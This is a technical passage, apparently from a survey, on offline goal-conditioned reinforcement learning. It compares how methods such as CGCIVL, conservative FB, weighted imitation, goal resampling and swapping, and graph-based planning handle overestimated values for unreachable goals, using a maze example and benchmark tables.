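CGCIVL uses the triangle inequality to stop the penalty from lowering the values of real routes too far. If a quasimetric network has the correct distances for the two parts of the trip from 0 to 10, the penalty can't push V(0,10) below −10. It can still lower V(0,Q) without limit, because no chain connects cell 0 to cell Q.

A simple way to do this would be to train a quasimetric network directly with the CGCIVL loss. However, forcing the intermediate estimates to obey the triangle inequality can slow learning. Ke and colleagues therefore train two networks side by side:

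1. An unrestricted network learns values with the GCIVL loss.
2. A quasimetric network, built with IQE, copies those values while the penalty pushes down its values for random goals.
3. For random goals, an extra squared-error term with weight ρ pulls the unrestricted network towards the quasimetric one.

In quasimetric distillation, about 80% of the goals used when the quasimetric network copies values come from later in the same trajectory, so that the distances in each chain are accurate. The agent then uses the unrestricted network to train two policies in the same way as HIQL.

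The second step is close to QRL, which also pushes random states as far apart as chains of recorded moves allow. The main difference is that CGCIVL's quasimetric network must also stay close to values learned by bootstrapping. This may be why CGCIVL doesn't collapse on robot-arm tasks, where QRL fails.

Ke and colleagues prove that, for any chosen margin, a small enough η keeps the value of a connected pair at or above the sum of the values along its chain minus that margin. They also claim a separation between connected and unconnected pairs, but that proof again needs α close to 1. Neither result protects a reachable goal that the recordings leave unconnected, such as Q. The penalty applies to Q just as it does to a goal behind a wall.

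### How well does CGCIVL work?

On the stitch data of the giant PointMaze, Ke and colleagues report 81% success for CGCIVL, compared with 50% for QRL, the next best method, and 0% for both GCIVL and HIQL. In the scene task, CGCIVL reaches 77%, compared with 51% for goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning (GCIQL).

Some of the other comparisons need care. On the giant AntMaze stitch data, Ke and colleagues report 25% for HIQL, while Bae and colleagues report 2%, as do Park and colleagues in the original OGBench results. Longer training probably explains the difference. Ke and colleagues trained for two million steps on this dataset and three million on the giant HumanoidMaze datasets, instead of OGBench's one million. These are the datasets where their HIQL scores are clearly above OGBench's, so they probably trained HIQL for longer too.

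| Dataset | HIQL, Park and colleagues | HIQL, Ke and colleagues | CGCIVL, Ke and colleagues | CGCIVL, rerun by Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze large, stitch | 13% | 13% | 98% | 79% |
| PointMaze giant, stitch | 0% | 0% | 81% | 47% |
| AntMaze large, stitch | 67% | 67% | 79% | 81% |
| AntMaze giant, stitch | 2% | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| HumanoidMaze giant, navigate | 12% | 24% | 29% | 10% |
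| HumanoidMaze giant, stitch | 3% | 6% | 34% | 15% |
| One cube | 15% | 15% | 84% | 23% |
| Scene | 38% | 38% | 77% | 56% |

On the giant AntMaze, the fair comparison for Ke and colleagues' 36% is therefore the 25% in their own results. Bae and colleagues instead compare the 36% with OGBench's 2%, which makes the penalty look far more effective than it probably was.

In the rerun by Kang and colleagues, which used two policies throughout, CGCIVL no longer leads QRL in the giant PointMaze (47% against 50%, with large variation between runs), but it is still far ahead of HIQL there. The drop on the one-cube task may come from the choice of policy. GCIVL's single policy does far better than HIQL's two on that task, so a CGCIVL agent with one policy would start from a much stronger baseline. Shorter training can't explain the drop, since the published run used the standard million steps.

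CGCIVL's most striking failure is on the nine-button puzzle, where it scores 13% and GCIQL scores 95%. The penalty probably does not explain this gap by hiding reachable goals. The board has only 512 colour patterns, so a large dataset of random presses should contain nearly all of them, and methods without the penalty do no better, with GCIVL at 6% and HIQL at 12%. Unlike these methods, GCIQL learns a value for each action, which probably helps more in choosing a button than accurate distances do. On the 16-button board, CGCIVL scores 32% and GCIQL 26%. Ke and colleagues report 0% for HIQL there, while OGBench reports 7%, so not every discrepancy in their table favours the baseline.

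Bae and colleagues also report results on harder data. When the agent sees only camera images, CGCIVL scores 30% on the medium AntMaze stitch data, compared with 87% for HIQL, but on the explore data from the same maze it scores 38% and HIQL scores 0%. In the AntMaze with random teleporters, CGCIVL scores 29% on the navigate data, compared with 42% for HIQL. The penalty can do little in that maze because lucky trips through a teleporter are recorded routes, so the values they inflate belong to connected pairs.

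### Which part of CGCIVL does the work?

Ke and colleagues tested η values of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on both giant PointMaze datasets. With η = 0, the agent struggled on both even with distillation, as expected, because the triangle inequality doesn't stop distances from being too short. They say that too large a penalty, such as η = 1, also hurts because the network then can't fit the correct values. They choose η by trying several candidates, which on a real robot would mean testing several agents.

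Without distillation, success fell sharply, most of all on the stitch data. Nothing then limits how far the penalty can lower values for connected pairs, so it makes real routes across recordings look too long. Without the two-level policy, performance suffered mainly over long distances and changed little on easier tasks. Of the three components, removing distillation best matches the worry about hidden routes, because the damage is greatest where the agent has to combine recordings.

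An experiment varying α provides further evidence that the penalty makes random goals useful. On the stitch data of the large PointMaze, where more random goals did not help GCIVL, lowering α greatly improved CGCIVL. On the navigate data, CGCIVL did better with a high α, and its performance was roughly stable from 0.7 to 1.0. However, changing α also changes the strength of the penalty, since the ratio 1/(1 − α) is 2 at α = 0.5 and 10 at α = 0.9. Some of the improvement from lowering α could therefore come from a gentler penalty instead of more training on random goals.

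In the giant PointMaze, CGCIVL's learned values vary with distance even far from the goal, so the policy has a gradient to follow. GCIVL's values are flat and already very low, so lowering them could not have produced this gradient by itself. The quasimetric network probably raised some values by joining short distances into long ones, while the penalty kept false shortcuts from making those distances too short.

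### Goals outside the data and near misses between recordings

The penalty draws its goals from the dataset, and the lower-bound theorem covers only goals that training can sample. No recording contains R or X, so training never penalizes either one, and nothing in the loss favours the right distance for them. X may therefore still look close to cells 2 and 8. If pushing random goals apart makes the network assign long distances to anything unfamiliar, R will look unreachable although it is six steps from cell 0.

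The guarantee for connected pairs has its own difficulty in continuous environments. It requires two recordings to share an exact state, which almost never happens with an ant or a humanoid. Suppose recording A passes through a state x and recording B through a very similar state x′. The triangle inequality then gives

d(0,10) ≤ d(0,x) + d(x,x′) + d(x′,10).

The states x and x′ come from different trajectories, so the penalty also pushes them apart. Only the network's tendency to treat similar states alike keeps d(x,x′) small. If the penalty adds five steps to each such join, a route through eight recordings, with seven joins, looks 35 steps longer than it is. The direct push may be weak because training seldom samples two such similar states as a pair, but the push on pairs around them can still move them apart. The method therefore depends on the same generalization that lets values leak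 through walls.

Success rates don't settle how much this matters. If joins became harder as states became more complex, stitching should lower success rates more for the ant and the humanoid than for the point. In the giant mazes, Ke and colleagues report success rates on navigate and stitch data of 80% and 81% for the point, 73% and 36% for the ant, and 29% and 34% for the humanoid. Only the ant shows the predicted drop, but if the humanoid often falls over, that would hide the effect.

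### Penalizing actions across all tasks at once

CGCIVL penalizes goals, while CQL penalizes actions for one task. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) penalize unrecorded actions across a range of tasks. Their agents learn from recordings without rewards, then receive a reward function at test time and must act on it without further training. Reaching a goal is the special case in which only one state carries a reward.

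These agents use forward-backward representations (FB), which predict the successor measure, meaning how much discounted time a policy will spend in each future state. FB approximates this measure with a dot product, F(s,a,z) · B(s₊), where s₊ is the future state and z is a vector representing the task. This vector is the average of B over states, with each state weighted by its reward. The action value is F(s,a,z) · z. For a single goal g, z points in the direction of B(g).

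FB chooses the next action by maximising this value, so it can overrate unrecorded actions for every task. Jeen and colleagues found that its predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller and poorer, while the agent's actual returns were low. They add a CQL penalty in one of two forms:

- **Value-conservative FB** lowers F(s,a,z) · z for high-valued actions and raises it for recorded ones, over tasks z drawn from a broad distribution.
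- **Measure-conservative FB** does the same with F(s,a,z) · B(s₊), over future states s₊ from the dataset. An action with unknown consequences then appears unlikely to lead to any recorded state.

One test used a maze dataset from which every action that moves the point left had been removed. The remaining moves were enough to reach two goals. Plain FB overrated the missing actions and reached neither goal, while the value-conservative version reached both.

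The penalty compares actions within the same task, so it doesn't correct errors that raise the values of all actions equally. It therefore doesn't lower V(s3,g1) when the moves that lead there are in the data. Unlike CGCIVL, however, it doesn't lower a goal's value merely because the goal comes from another recording.

The main tests used 17 tasks, including walking and running as well as reaching goals, with only 100,000 recorded transitions per dataset. To find out why the value-conservative version did best, Jeen and colleagues also built one that takes all its tasks from states in the dataset:

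| Method | Tasks used in the penalty | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FB | None | 99 |
| Directed value-conservative FB | Recorded states only | 108 |
| Measure-conservative FB | Mixture of both | 136 |
| Value-conservative FB | Broad distribution | 148 |

Restricting FB's penalty to recorded states removed most of its benefit. CGCIVL has the same restriction, which suggests that penalizing only recorded goals may leave much of the overestimation in place when data are scarce. The comparison is indirect, because FB's penalty acts on actions and many of the test tasks have no single goal. Sampling unrecorded goals would also be harder for CGCIVL, because its penalty would lower the value of every sampled goal, including reachable ones. FB's penalty compares actions, so it can use any vector z without implying that the task is impossible.

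With the full datasets, pessimism did not lower the overall score. Plain FB scored 256, the value-conservative version 267 and the measure-conservative version 271. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also says that pessimism doesn't hurt performance on large, diverse data, and counts this as an advantage. But these averages don't separate goals that the data cover from goals they miss, so a loss on the latter could go unnoticed.

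On narrower datasets, which mostly recorded an agent doing a single task, plain FB scored only a tenth as high as CQL trained for that task. The two penalties multiplied FB's score by 5.6 and 6.8, but neither brought it up to CQL's. Jeen and colleagues suspect that narrow data require a more carefully chosen penalty strength. Even in their main experiments, a fixed strength gave fragile results, so they adjusted it throughout training.

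## Does staying close to recorded actions and goals avoid the error?

A support constraint limits what the agent learns from, either to actions that occur in the recordings or to goals that seem reachable, whereas pessimism lets the agent consider any action or goal and lowers the values that the data don't support. The simplest support constraint uses no value function.

### Imitation without a value function

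Goal-conditioned imitation treats every recording as a demonstration of how to reach the states it passes through. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm called GCSL (goal-conditioned supervised learning) in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. It relabels goals in hindsight and maximises the average of

log π(a | s,g)

over the relabeled examples. Ghosh and colleagues designed GCSL for an agent that keeps collecting new trajectories, but an offline agent can run a single round of it.

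Without a value function, the agent can't overvalue a goal, and no error can spread from one state's estimate to another's. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that in a deterministic environment, a policy that comes within ε of the ideal imitator in every state loses less than εT in success probability over T steps. But the proof assumes that the recorded agent sometimes takes every action in every state, and in the maze recordings the agent only moves one way along the corridor.

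Imitation also can't stitch recorded behaviours together. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) gives a five-state example in which one recorded behaviour leads from state 2 to state 3 and another from state 3 to state 4, but neither leads from state 2 to state 4. More recordings of the same two behaviours don't help, because neither pairs state 2 with goal 4. In the maze, GCSL never trains on cell 0 with goal 10. The robot may still set off correctly, because cell 0 has only one recorded move, but at a junction it would have to guess.

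GCSL has two further weaknesses. It gives a roundabout route as much weight as a direct one, so when Yang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained it on random movements of a point in *Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL*, the resulting policy took detours. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that GCSL also learns nothing from failures, because relabeling discards the goals that a trajectory missed, as it does with the planning agents described earlier.

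### Weighting imitation by advantage

The usual way to favour direct routes is to give each recorded action the weight exp(βA). Here A(s,a,g) is the advantage, r + γV(s′,g) − V(s,g), which measures how much better the action turned out than the state's value predicted. Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Q-WSL* that such weighting amounts to maximising the advantage while staying within a fixed distance of the relabeled behaviour. If the policy can represent any distribution, the result is

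π(a | s,g) ∝ π_β(a | s,g) · exp(βA(s,a,g)),

where π_β is the recorded behaviour. An action with zero probability under π_β keeps zero probability, however high its estimated value.

But a bad value can still shift probability between recorded actions. In the four-state example, the correct move a leads to s2, with a value of −1, and the move a′ leads to the dead end s3. V(s1,g1) cancels when comparing the two moves, so only the values of s2 and s3 matter. If both moves are equally common, a′ gets these probabilities:

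| V(s3,g1) | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (inflated) | 73% | 95% | >99.9% |
| −2 | 27% | 5% | <0.1% |
| −100 (unreachable) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even if only one recorded move in a thousand is a′, the inflated value gives it a probability of 96% at β = 10. Most implementations therefore cap the weights. With a cap of 10 and V(s1,g1) close to −2, the probability of a′ falls to about 1%, but the cap also limits how far the policy can favour a rare move that is really better.

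These figures assume that the policy trains on random goals. If it trains only on goals that are later states of the same trajectory, a′ is never paired with g1, because the trajectory containing a′ never reaches g1. The policy then learns a, no matter how inflated V(s3,g1) is. An inflated value can shift weight only between recorded moves that both led to the goal, for example towards a detour through an overvalued region. Restricting goals therefore protects the policy more than restricting actions does, but, as in GCSL, the policy gets no training on states paired with goals from other trajectories, so its actions for those pairs are guesses.

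Even with this restriction, success depends heavily on the choice of value function. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained policies by advantage weighting on four kinds of learned values, using only later states of the same trajectory as goals. They tried 64 combinations of learning rate and β for each kind. In the large AntMaze, the best policy succeeded 17% of the time with GCIVL's values and 55% with QRL's. With one cube, the figures were 91% and 18%.

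Töpperwien and colleagues also checked whether the advantage of a recorded move is higher for a goal that its trajectory later reached than for a random goal. For GCIVL, this was true in 56% of comparisons in the medium AntMaze and 67% in the scene task, where guessing would give 50%. The values may still be good despite these low figures, because a correct step often makes progress towards many goals. In our maze, the move from cell 0 to cell 1 brings the robot one step closer to every other cell it can reach. Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning scored only 41% on this test in the scene task, yet it produced the best policy there, with 87% success.

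The guarantee that a policy stays close to recorded actions is also weaker for a neural network than the formula suggests. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes advantage weighting as keeping the policy inside the convex hull of the recorded actions, which includes their averages. If half of the recordings steer left around a pillar and half steer right, a policy that outputs a single bell curve over steering angles may learn to average the two and drive straight into the pillar.

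### WGCSL and GoFAR

Two methods from 2022 made weighted imitation a standard approach to offline goal-reaching. Yang and colleagues proposed WGCSL (weighted GCSL), which multiplies three weights:

- γ^(i − t), where t is the time of the action and i the time at which the trajectory reached the goal. With γ = 0.99, a route of 10 steps gets about 2.5 times the weight of one of 100 steps.
- exp(A), capped at 10.
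- A factor of 1 if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and 0.05 otherwise. The threshold rises during training until only the top 20% of advantages exceed it, so that the policy commits to one good route instead of averaging several.

WGCSL keeps the policy near the recorded actions, but its value function bootstraps from the action that the current policy would choose in the next state, which may not be in the data. Implicit Q-learning avoids bootstrapping from actions outside the data.

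*How Far I'll Go* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2022) introduces GoFAR, which imagines an expert that teleports to the goal. It trains the agent to visit the same states as this expert, as far as the environment permits, while staying close to the data. The result is again weighted imitation, but GoFAR needs no hindsight relabeling. It also finishes training the value function before it starts on the policy, so the policy's choices can't affect the values.

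In their derivation, Ma and colleagues assume that the data cover the states that satisfy each goal. They describe this as a technical condition to avoid dividing by zero, but it excludes unrecorded goals from the analysis. GoFAR still depends on accurate values, since an inflated value at the next state increases a recorded action's weight.

### Choosing goals that seem reachable

*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* constrains goals instead of actions. It trains a classifier on in-trajectory pairs, which are known to be reachable, and random pairs, which may or may not be. It then gives more weight in training to random goals that the classifier rates as likely to be reachable.

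This kind of training is called positive-unlabeled learning. Suppose a share η of the random pairs is reachable. Treating all random pairs as unreachable would penalise the classifier for recognising that share. The method therefore estimates the loss on the unreachable pairs as

(loss on random pairs, all labelled unreachable) − η · (loss on known reachable pairs, labelled unreachable),

and replaces a negative result with zero to prevent overfitting. It adds η times the ordinary loss on the known reachable pairs. The published setting is η = 0.5, whatever the true share. The correction also assumes that reachable random pairs resemble in-trajectory pairs, although goals in other trajectories are often further away.

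The classifier C is a logistic regression with a single input, the learned value Q(s,a,g), and its output lies between 0 and 1. Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the agent, and weights each random goal by

exp(C(Q(s,a,g))) / (average of exp(C) over random goals).

The exponential keeps every weight above zero, in case Q is too low for a reachable goal. It also limits the effect of the weighting, because C can't exceed 1 and the most promising goal therefore gets at most e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the least promising one. If 10% of random goals are reachable, they get only about 23% of the total weight, even with a perfect classifier.

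The experiments used two tasks with a simulated arm and four with a simulated hand. The recordings mixed expert and random trajectories, and each result averages ten training runs. Among the agents were TD3BC, which maximises Q while imitating recorded actions, and MCQ, which instead restrains the values of unrecorded actions. Some of their scores were:

| Task | Expert share | TD3BC | TD3BC, resampled | MCQ | MCQ, resampled |
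|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 50% | 28.2 | 34.2 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| Push an object | 10% | 4.6 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 |
| Rotate a block | 50% | 32.8 | 49.4 | 18.8 | 28.5 |
| Rotate a block | 10% | 17.9 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 24.8 |
| Rotate an egg | 50% | 34.0 | 48.2 | 11.4 | 15.2 |
| Rotate an egg | 10% | 7.8 | 20.7 | 4.5 | 8.6 |

The paper's conclusion that the benefit shrinks when expert data are scarce holds for the block task, but not for TD3BC in the pushing task, where the gain was 6 points with 50% expert data and 24 points with 10%.

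### Can the classifier correct the values it reads?

A logistic regression whose only input is Q can adjust only a threshold and how sharply the score changes around it. It ranks pairs in the same order as Q, or in exactly the reverse order. An unreachable goal with an inflated value of −5 therefore gets the same score as a reachable goal whose correct value is −5. In the four-state example, the wrong move a′ has a Q of −1 for goal g1 and the right move a has −2, so the wrong move gets a higher score for reaching the goal and is resampled for training more often.

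It may also slow the correction of such errors. As the loop example showed, the value of an unreachable goal can fall to its correct level if training keeps including that goal. A method that trains on unreachable goals less often makes fewer updates that could lower their values. The effect should be small here because the weights differ by a factor of at most 2.7. The paper acknowledges that its method depends on reliable Q-values.

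The gains probably have another source. TD3BC imitates the recorded action for whatever goal it draws, so a random goal often teaches it an action unrelated to that goal. Favouring goals with high Q removes some of these examples. This would explain why resampling makes such a large difference for TD3BC in the pushing task but hardly any for MCQ, which doesn't imitate recorded actions in this way. But resampling also helps MCQ with the block and the egg, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

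The paper plots the weights for goals throughout a two-dimensional maze when the agent starts in one corner. The method gives low weight to a region the agent can't reach and higher weight along routes that combine recordings. This shows that the ranking can be sensible when the values are good, but the paper doesn't test the ranking with values known to be inflated.

### Swapping goals between recordings

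Goal swapping accepts every random goal. *Swapped goal-conditioned offline reinforcement learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes a recorded move, replaces its goal with one from another trajectory, and recomputes the reward. This lets bootstrapping stitch trajectories together. The method assumes that the agent can reach every goal from every state, although the paper acknowledges that the data contain no route to some swapped goals.

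In a point maze, swapping raised TD3BC's average reward from 28 to 51. It also raised the average reward of the paper's own agent, which combines TD3BC's objective with advantage weighting, from 35 to 58. The maze suits the assumption well because the agent can go anywhere in it. With the simulated hand, swapping slightly lowered the second agent's reward on three of four tasks, but these differences are small compared with the variation between test episodes. Swapping adds no protection against overestimation, because it creates the same kind of unconnected pairs that cause the error in the four-state example.

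Swapping goals is riskier for pure imitation, which has no value function to reject a bad example. If a recorded step from cell 3 to cell 4 gets Q as its new goal, the policy learns to walk away from Q. Ghugare and colleagues instead take a goal that the recording reached, find a nearby state in another recording, and use a later state from that second recording as the new goal. Recording A reaches cell 5 and recording B continues from there to cell 10, so the policy can train on the move right in cell 0 with goal 10. This stitches the two recordings together without learning any values. Across ten environments, it improved imitation's success on unseen combinations by a factor of up to 2.5.

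However, the method needs a measure of which states are nearby, and *MGDA* (Lei, Zhang and Wang, 2024) points out that clustering by position can group states on opposite sides of a wall. Suppose another recording runs left from cell 4 to cell 2, and the clustering groups cell 2 with cell 8. The policy then trains on moving left in cell 4 when given goal 10, which is the same wrong turn that leaking values cause. A distance measure can therefore introduce the same false generalization even without a value function.

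Lei and colleagues instead learn a model that predicts the result of each recorded action. They accept a neighbouring state only if the model predicts that its recorded action will lead to the original goal in one step. The model's error can grow with the distance between the two states, so they also train its predictions to change smoothly. The method outperformed both random swapping and clustering in maze tasks that require stitching.

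### Letting the value choose among imitated actions

Work from 2026 tests more directly how much a support constraint protects against bad value estimates. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes two common alternatives to advantage weighting. One trains the policy to maximise Q plus an imitation term, as TD3BC does. The other, rejection sampling, trains a policy only by imitation, draws N actions from it at each step, and takes the one with the highest Q.

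*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second approach because the values never influence the imitation policy and so can't gradually pull it away from the data. The researchers marked out a region meant to contain 95% of an imitation policy's actions and counted how often each policy's actions fell outside it. This happened 6.8% of the time for the imitation policy, 16.8% for a policy like TD3BC, and 31.3% for an advantage-weighted policy. The actions outside the region also tended to have higher estimated values. In practice, advantage weighting did not keep the policy as close to the data as its formula implies.

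Across 30 OGBench tasks, switching to rejection sampling raised the average success of an agent with implicit Q-learning values from 48% to 68%. Even ordinary Q-learning, which maximises over unrecorded actions, worked well in several environments. But the results for individual tasks show that bad values can still lower success. In the table, each agent except the first chooses among actions proposed by the same kind of imitation policy. The "transitive" values use the triangle inequality to estimate long distances.

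| Task | Imitation alone | Implicit Q-learning | Transitive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, task 2 | 24% | 11% | 27% | 23% |
| HumanoidMaze medium, task 3 | 13% | 19% | 40% | 0% |
| HumanoidMaze medium, task 5 | 8% | 57% | 92% | 0% |
| 16-button puzzle, average | 1% | 84% | 54% | 87% |

In the two HumanoidMaze tasks, the agent did worse using Q-learning's values than with imitation alone, even though nearly all the actions it chose between resembled recorded ones. Staying close to recorded actions evidently didn't prevent this drop in performance, but the experiment doesn't show whether the values were too high or merely ranked the actions in the wrong order.

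Success also depends on the number of candidates, N. With two cubes and implicit Q-learning values, it rose from 5% with one candidate to 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32. If the errors were equally large for all candidates, adding more would normally stop helping but not reduce success. The decline is easier to explain if the rarest proposals have the most inflated values, which is Lin and colleagues' explanation. A small N therefore acts as a support constraint, and N can be changed without retraining.

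### Requests outside the data

If the robot may use only the moves in recordings A, B and C, it has exactly one move in each cell of the corridor, the next step towards cell 10. Inflated values then can't do harm, because the robot has no other move to choose, and it will never push against the wall in cell 0.

But the robot will also do the same thing for every goal. If the user asks for R, which is six steps from cell 0, the robot walks past the side passage, because no recording contains the step from cell 3 into P. If the user asks for X, which the robot can't reach, it follows the same path. No recorded move begins in cell 10, so a strict constraint allows no action there, and a neural network would have to extrapolate.

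Imitation gives no warning in either case, because every goal in its training data was one that the trajectory reached. A value function could in principle give one, but its estimates for R and X are extrapolations. Resampling doesn't help, because it only reweights goals that occur in the dataset.

Even for recorded goals, the constraint is useful only if the recorded actions are good. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single-level policy methods struggle wherever the recorded transitions are poor, because they all favour what the dataset contains. Lin and colleagues describe the same limit for rejection sampling, where no value function can select the right action if the imitation policy never proposes it.

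## Can planning through recorded states replace distant value estimates?

Most of the remedies so far try to make a value function reliable over any distance. A planner can instead use it only over short distances and find longer routes by search. Over short distances, the recorded data contain many examples and a wrong move changes the value noticeably. The planner treats recorded states as the nodes of a graph, joins two nodes if the learned distance d = −V between them is short, and looks for the shortest path.

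Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, added such a search to an ordinary goal-conditioned agent:

1. Take 1,000 states from the agent's memory as nodes.
2. Compute d for every ordered pair of nodes, and keep the edge only if d is below a threshold.
3. Attach the current state and the goal to the graph by the same rule.
4. Find the shortest path, and give the policy the first node on it as a waypoint.

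Their agent learned online in simulated houses, from camera images. With search, it reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90% of the time. The success rate of every earlier method they tested fell quickly with distance. In 22 new houses, the agent collected 1,000 random observations to build a graph, without further training. It reached 40% of goals 20 steps away, while the same policy without search reached almost none.

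### One false edge captures the shortest path

Suppose the graph has five nodes, cells 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 of the maze, and the planner keeps edges of up to three steps. The network's distance estimates are all correct except the one between cells 2 and 8, which is again two steps instead of six.

```
correct edges:  0 --2--> 2 --3--> 5 --3--> 8 --2--> 10    total 10
false edge:              2 -------2------> 8              total 6
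```

The shortest path is now 0, 2, 8, 10, with a length of 6, because the overestimated value creates a false shortcut from cell 2 to cell 8. In cell 2, the robot receives cell 8 as its waypoint and pushes against the wall of X.

The threshold doesn't catch this error because it applies to estimated lengths. It would remove the edge from 2 to 8 if the estimate were the correct six steps, but it keeps the edge because the estimate is two. Lowering the threshold to two steps makes things worse because it removes both edges of cell 5, and the only remaining route then uses the false edge.

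Shortest-path search tends to select underestimated distances for the same reason that picking the best-looking waypoint tends to select overvalued ones. A graph of 1,000 nodes has about a million ordered pairs. If the network badly underestimates one distance in 10,000, the graph contains about 100 false shortcuts, which Eysenbach and colleagues call "wormholes".

Training three value networks independently and combining their distances reduced the problem. If one network puts cells 2 and 8 two steps apart and the other two give the correct six, the average is 4.7, which exceeds the three-step limit for an edge. This raised success by 10–20% for goals at least ten steps away. When the networks shared their first layers, their errors were highly correlated and the wormholes came back. An ensemble therefore can't remove an error that all its members make, and they probably all make the error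 of leaking value through walls.

### False peaks in the value function

Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, used a graph in a different way. Their agents first explored out of curiosity, seeking out situations where several learned models of the environment disagreed, and then had to reach goals without any further practice. Many failed because they got stuck at a false peak, a state s* for which

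max V(s,g) over all states > V(s*,g) > max V(s′,g) over the other states reachable in one step.

An agent that always moves to the next state with the highest estimated value will stay at s* if it can. With the straight-line values from earlier, cell 0 is a false peak for goal 10 because its value is −2.0 and its only neighbour's is −2.2, while the goal's is 0.

A correct value function has no such peaks. Under the (0, 1) reward, which Bagatella and Martius use, the correct value of any state short of the goal is at most γ times the highest value among the possible next states. Since γ is below 1, at least one next state must have a higher value, unless the agent can't reach the goal. In that case all these values are 0, so there is no peak. A false peak is therefore always an estimation error. Some estimation errors don't create false peaks, however. For example, a value function that is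 30 too high everywhere has none.

The depth of a peak is the largest number of steps within which the agent can reach no state of higher value. From cell 0, no state within eight steps has a value above −2.0, but cell 9, nine steps away, has −1.0, so the depth is 8. An agent can escape such a peak by planning with a learned model of the environment. The planner simulates many sequences of H actions, picks the one that ends in the state with the highest value, carries out its first action and plans again. Bagatella and Martius prove that if the model and the search are perfect and the environment is deterministic, a planner that executes its whole plan before replanning reaches a higher value whenever H exceeds the depth of every peak. A policy trained to maximise the value of the next state is equivalent to a planner with H = 1, so it gets stuck even at shallow peaks.

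Increasing the lookahead H doesn't help the robot at Q in the side passage, because no state has a higher value for goal 10 than Q.

In practice H was 10 or 15, because longer plans exploited errors in the learned model. For deeper peaks, Bagatella and Martius replace the distant value V(s,g) with the product of the short-range values along the shortest path through recorded states. Under the (0, 1) reward, multiplying values is equivalent to adding distances. The planner scores the end of each imagined sequence by this product instead of sending the agent to waypoints one by one, because nearby waypoints made the maze agent slow down to avoid overshooting them.

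The method automatically sets the threshold to the strictest value that still links the agent to the goal. In the five-node graph, that value would be two steps, which would keep only the false route. If all 11 cells of the corridor were nodes, a threshold of one step would be enough and would remove the false edge. The graph therefore needs densely spaced nodes, and Bagatella and Martius acknowledge that with sparse data it can reproduce the value function's errors. They sample nodes more often from thinly covered regions; sampling uniformly instead sharply reduced success on long tasks.

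### Results in four environments

Each dataset held 200,000 exploratory transitions, about two hours of experience at 30 steps per second. The values came from TD3, a standard learning algorithm with no correction for offline data.

| Environment | Policy alone | With planning | With planning and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large point maze | 14% | 30% | 71% |
| Room with buttons to press in order | 27% | 23% | 41% |
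| Arm pushing an object | 8% | 69% | 65% |
| Robot in a kitchen | 11% | 38% | 37% |

The graph helped on the two long tasks, the maze and the button room, and made little difference on the two shorter ones, pushing and kitchen. A planner with no learned values, which only checked whether an imagined state was close enough to the goal, scored 73% on pushing and 43% on kitchen, so learned values were evidently unnecessary for those tasks. The same planner scored 3% in the maze and 10% in the button room, so those are the tasks that test whether a graph can correct distant value estimates.

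Bagatella and Martius also compared TD3 with algorithms designed for offline data and found no consistent benefit. One of these, MOPO, penalizes transitions generated by its learned model when the model is uncertain about them. Combined with planning, it beat TD3 in the pushing task (88% against 69%) and the kitchen (44% against 38%), but scored only about 3% in both the maze and the button room. Weighted imitation also did better than TD3 in some environments and worse in others. The offline algorithms probably gave no consistent benefit because curious exploration covers the environment evenly, which leaves fewer actions unsupported by the data to overvalue. The comparison provides little evidence about penalties on random goals, since none of the methods used one.

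Attempts to feed such corrections back into the value function have gone badly. Bagatella and Martius tried penalizing the values of false peaks, using a penalty like the one in conservative Q-learning, but it was sensitive to its settings and often made the estimates too pessimistic. Eysenbach and colleagues tried using path lengths from the graph to limit the values during training, but this slowed learning and sometimes prevented convergence.

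Planning is slower than using the policy alone, which could choose more than 100 actions per second, compared with three for the planner and about one every three seconds with the graph. Planning also needs a reliable model of the environment, which an ordinary offline dataset may not support. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained such models on recordings of an agent pushing a block, then used them to plan how to avoid the block. Planning failed, although each position and each action had appeared in the recordings, if not together. The recordings nearly always paired positions far from the block with moves towards it, so the models had learned to predict that movement whatever the action.

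### A graph without a model of the environment

*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, GAS, that needs no such model. GAS uses the GCIVL loss to learn an embedding in which the straight-line distance between two states approximates the travel time between them. It groups the recorded states into clusters spaced at regular intervals of this distance and joins nearby clusters, at most eight units apart in AntMaze, to form a graph. A low-level policy learns to move in a given direction in the embedding, and the graph supplies the directions.

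GAS builds its graph only from efficient stretches of the recordings. For each state, it compares the direction to the state reached a fixed number of steps later with the direction to the state reached after covering the corresponding distance. If the two directions differ, the robot was probably wandering, and GAS leaves the state out. On the stitch data of the giant AntMaze, GAS kept 8% of a million states and grouped them into 1,966 nodes. This filtering raised success from 75% to 88%.

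HIQL scored 1% in the same test. The graph probably accounts for most of the difference, because a method with the same kind of embedding but a learned high-level policy scored 0%. On the noisy explore data of the large AntMaze, GAS scored 94% and HIQL scored 3%.

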